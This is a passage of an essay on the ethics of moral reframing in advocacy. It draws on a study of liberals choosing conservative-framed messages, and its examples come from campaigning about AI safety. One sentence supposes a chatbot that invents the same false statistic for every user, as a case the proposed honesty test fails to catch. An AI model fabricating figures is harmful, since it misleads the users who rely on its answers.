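In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) studied how people feel about using the technique. They asked 249 American liberals who cared about the environment to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives and choose between two nearly identical opening messages. One used liberal wording and mentioned poor communities and "greedy corporations", while the other appealed to national pride and duty.

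About 73 per cent chose the conservative message. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much they wanted to be true to their own values raised the odds of choosing the liberal message by about half. Each extra point on the scale of how much they had chosen for effectiveness cut those odds by about 40 per cent.

The people who chose the conservative message weren't entirely comfortable with it. They rated their positive feelings about it, such as sincerity, at an average of 3.09 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for the message they had turned down. Their negative feelings, such as feeling dishonest or disgusted with themselves, were close to the bottom of the scale for both messages. Those who chose the liberal message felt more positive about their choice, at 3.75 against 3.17 for the message they had turned down.

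These feelings are a poor measure of honesty. One participant thought the conservative message might work better in some places but rejected it because it "felt too disingenuous", even though it was an appeal to protect the environment, which the participant wanted to do. Another chose it and explained that not being conservative "doesn't mean that I don't believe those things either". For that person, the message was a true reason that happened to suit the audience, though the same words could be insincere from someone who didn't believe them.

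The study has other limits. Participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice made on instinct. The workshop was also imaginary, and it is easier to choose a patriotic message on a screen than to deliver it to sceptical neighbours who may ask whether you mean it. Since all the participants were liberals, the study doesn't show how conservatives would feel about borrowing liberal values.

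### Respect for the listener

A message can be honest even when the sender chose it out of contempt for the audience. One of Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla's participants chose the conservative message because they thought conservatives "most likely applaud the suffering of those they disagree with". Another thought conservatives had no compassion and cared only about what they could get out of the environment. The message contained neither view, so the imaginary audience would not have known about them.

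Such beliefs are probably wrong as well as insulting, since most conservatives in Reinero and colleagues' experiments put care and compassion first. And if the advocate thinks her listeners don't care about anyone else's suffering, she won't mention it, so she won't find out that she's mistaken.

Stereotypes of rural and older people can be kinder but do similar damage. An advocate may assume that a farmer can't follow an argument about AI escaping human control, so she tells him only about scams and job losses. Saying "outside inspectors" instead of "third-party evaluations" is considerate because it makes the same idea easier to understand, but leaving out an idea because she doubts he could understand it is condescending. The watermelon grower who asked Tom Perriello about rogue bots had thought of that risk on his own.

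Some researchers also doubt that liberals should appeal to loyalty, authority and purity at all. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla mention some who don't regard these as moral values, because they go together with authoritarian attitudes, and others who fear that invoking them will make listeners more conservative in general. The worry about authoritarianism seems exaggerated. Loyalty to his neighbours can make a farmer keep outsiders away, but it can also make him sit up all night with a sick friend, and an advocate can appeal to that kind of loyalty without encouraging him to exclude outsiders.

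Advocates can best avoid stereotyping people by asking them what they think, and the answers may change the advocates' minds too. Rawls allowed for this when he said that the misunderstanding might be on both sides. In the argument on LessWrong, both the canvasser and the commenter treated machines taking control and companies having control as separate subjects. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they are connected. Common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance are related to the safety community's fear of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence over a society run by AI. The farmer's complaint about technology companies might therefore be about a part of the advocate's own subject that she had neglected.

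He might also change what she asks for. Suppose he says he has watched a few large meat-packers gain influence over the agency that inspects them, and he expects AI companies to do the same. If that persuades her to write rules against inspectors taking jobs in the industry, the conversation has improved her law.

Listening only to persuade people would be less admirable, and it may not work. In the video experiment on canvassing, attentive listening added nothing to a story's effect, so an advocate's best reason for listening may be that she could learn something.

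### Could she show every version to everyone?

As a rough test of honesty, an advocate can ask whether she would be willing to show every version of her message to every audience. She can imagine putting the farmer's leaflet, the student's forum post and the church talk together on one web page.

The test identifies several of the problems. If the congregation read a forum post in which she called religion a delusion, they would see that her talk of false gods was an act. A student who read the leaflet would ask what scams had to do with chip exports. But the farmer and the student would have no reason for resentment if they read each other's messages about safety tests, because the messages make the same request with different examples.

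But the test is too strict about embarrassment. A graduate student might wince at a leaflet full of flags, and a churchgoer might find the student's version cold. Voters in Hersh and Schaffner's experiment rated a candidate lower for promising to work for a group they didn't belong to, though the promise wasn't a lie. Some details are also private. If the farmer says his mother lost her savings to a phone scam, the advocate can mention it to him later but shouldn't put it on the web page. The test works better if she asks whether anyone would discover that she had misled them, not whether they would like what they read.

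The test is too lax about faults that appear in every version. An advocate who gives everyone the same false statistic passes, as would a chatbot that invented the same figure for every user. She also passes if all her messages leave out her fear of extinction or who is paying the sheriff. And the test can't detect side effects, such as moral arguments making people less willing to compromise.

It also doesn't catch contempt, because both messages in the workshop study could have appeared on the same page without embarrassing anyone. The advocate could also ask herself whether she would let the farmer read her notes on why she chose his version. She could comfortably show him a note that said, "He has grandchildren, so I started with chatbots and children, though losing control of AI worries me more." The participant who thought conservatives applaud suffering would have to hide the notes,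 as would an advocate who had written that older people scare easily.

Even this second question depends on what she believes. If she thinks a made-up figure is true, she will happily show him the leaflet and the notes, so she still has to check her facts.
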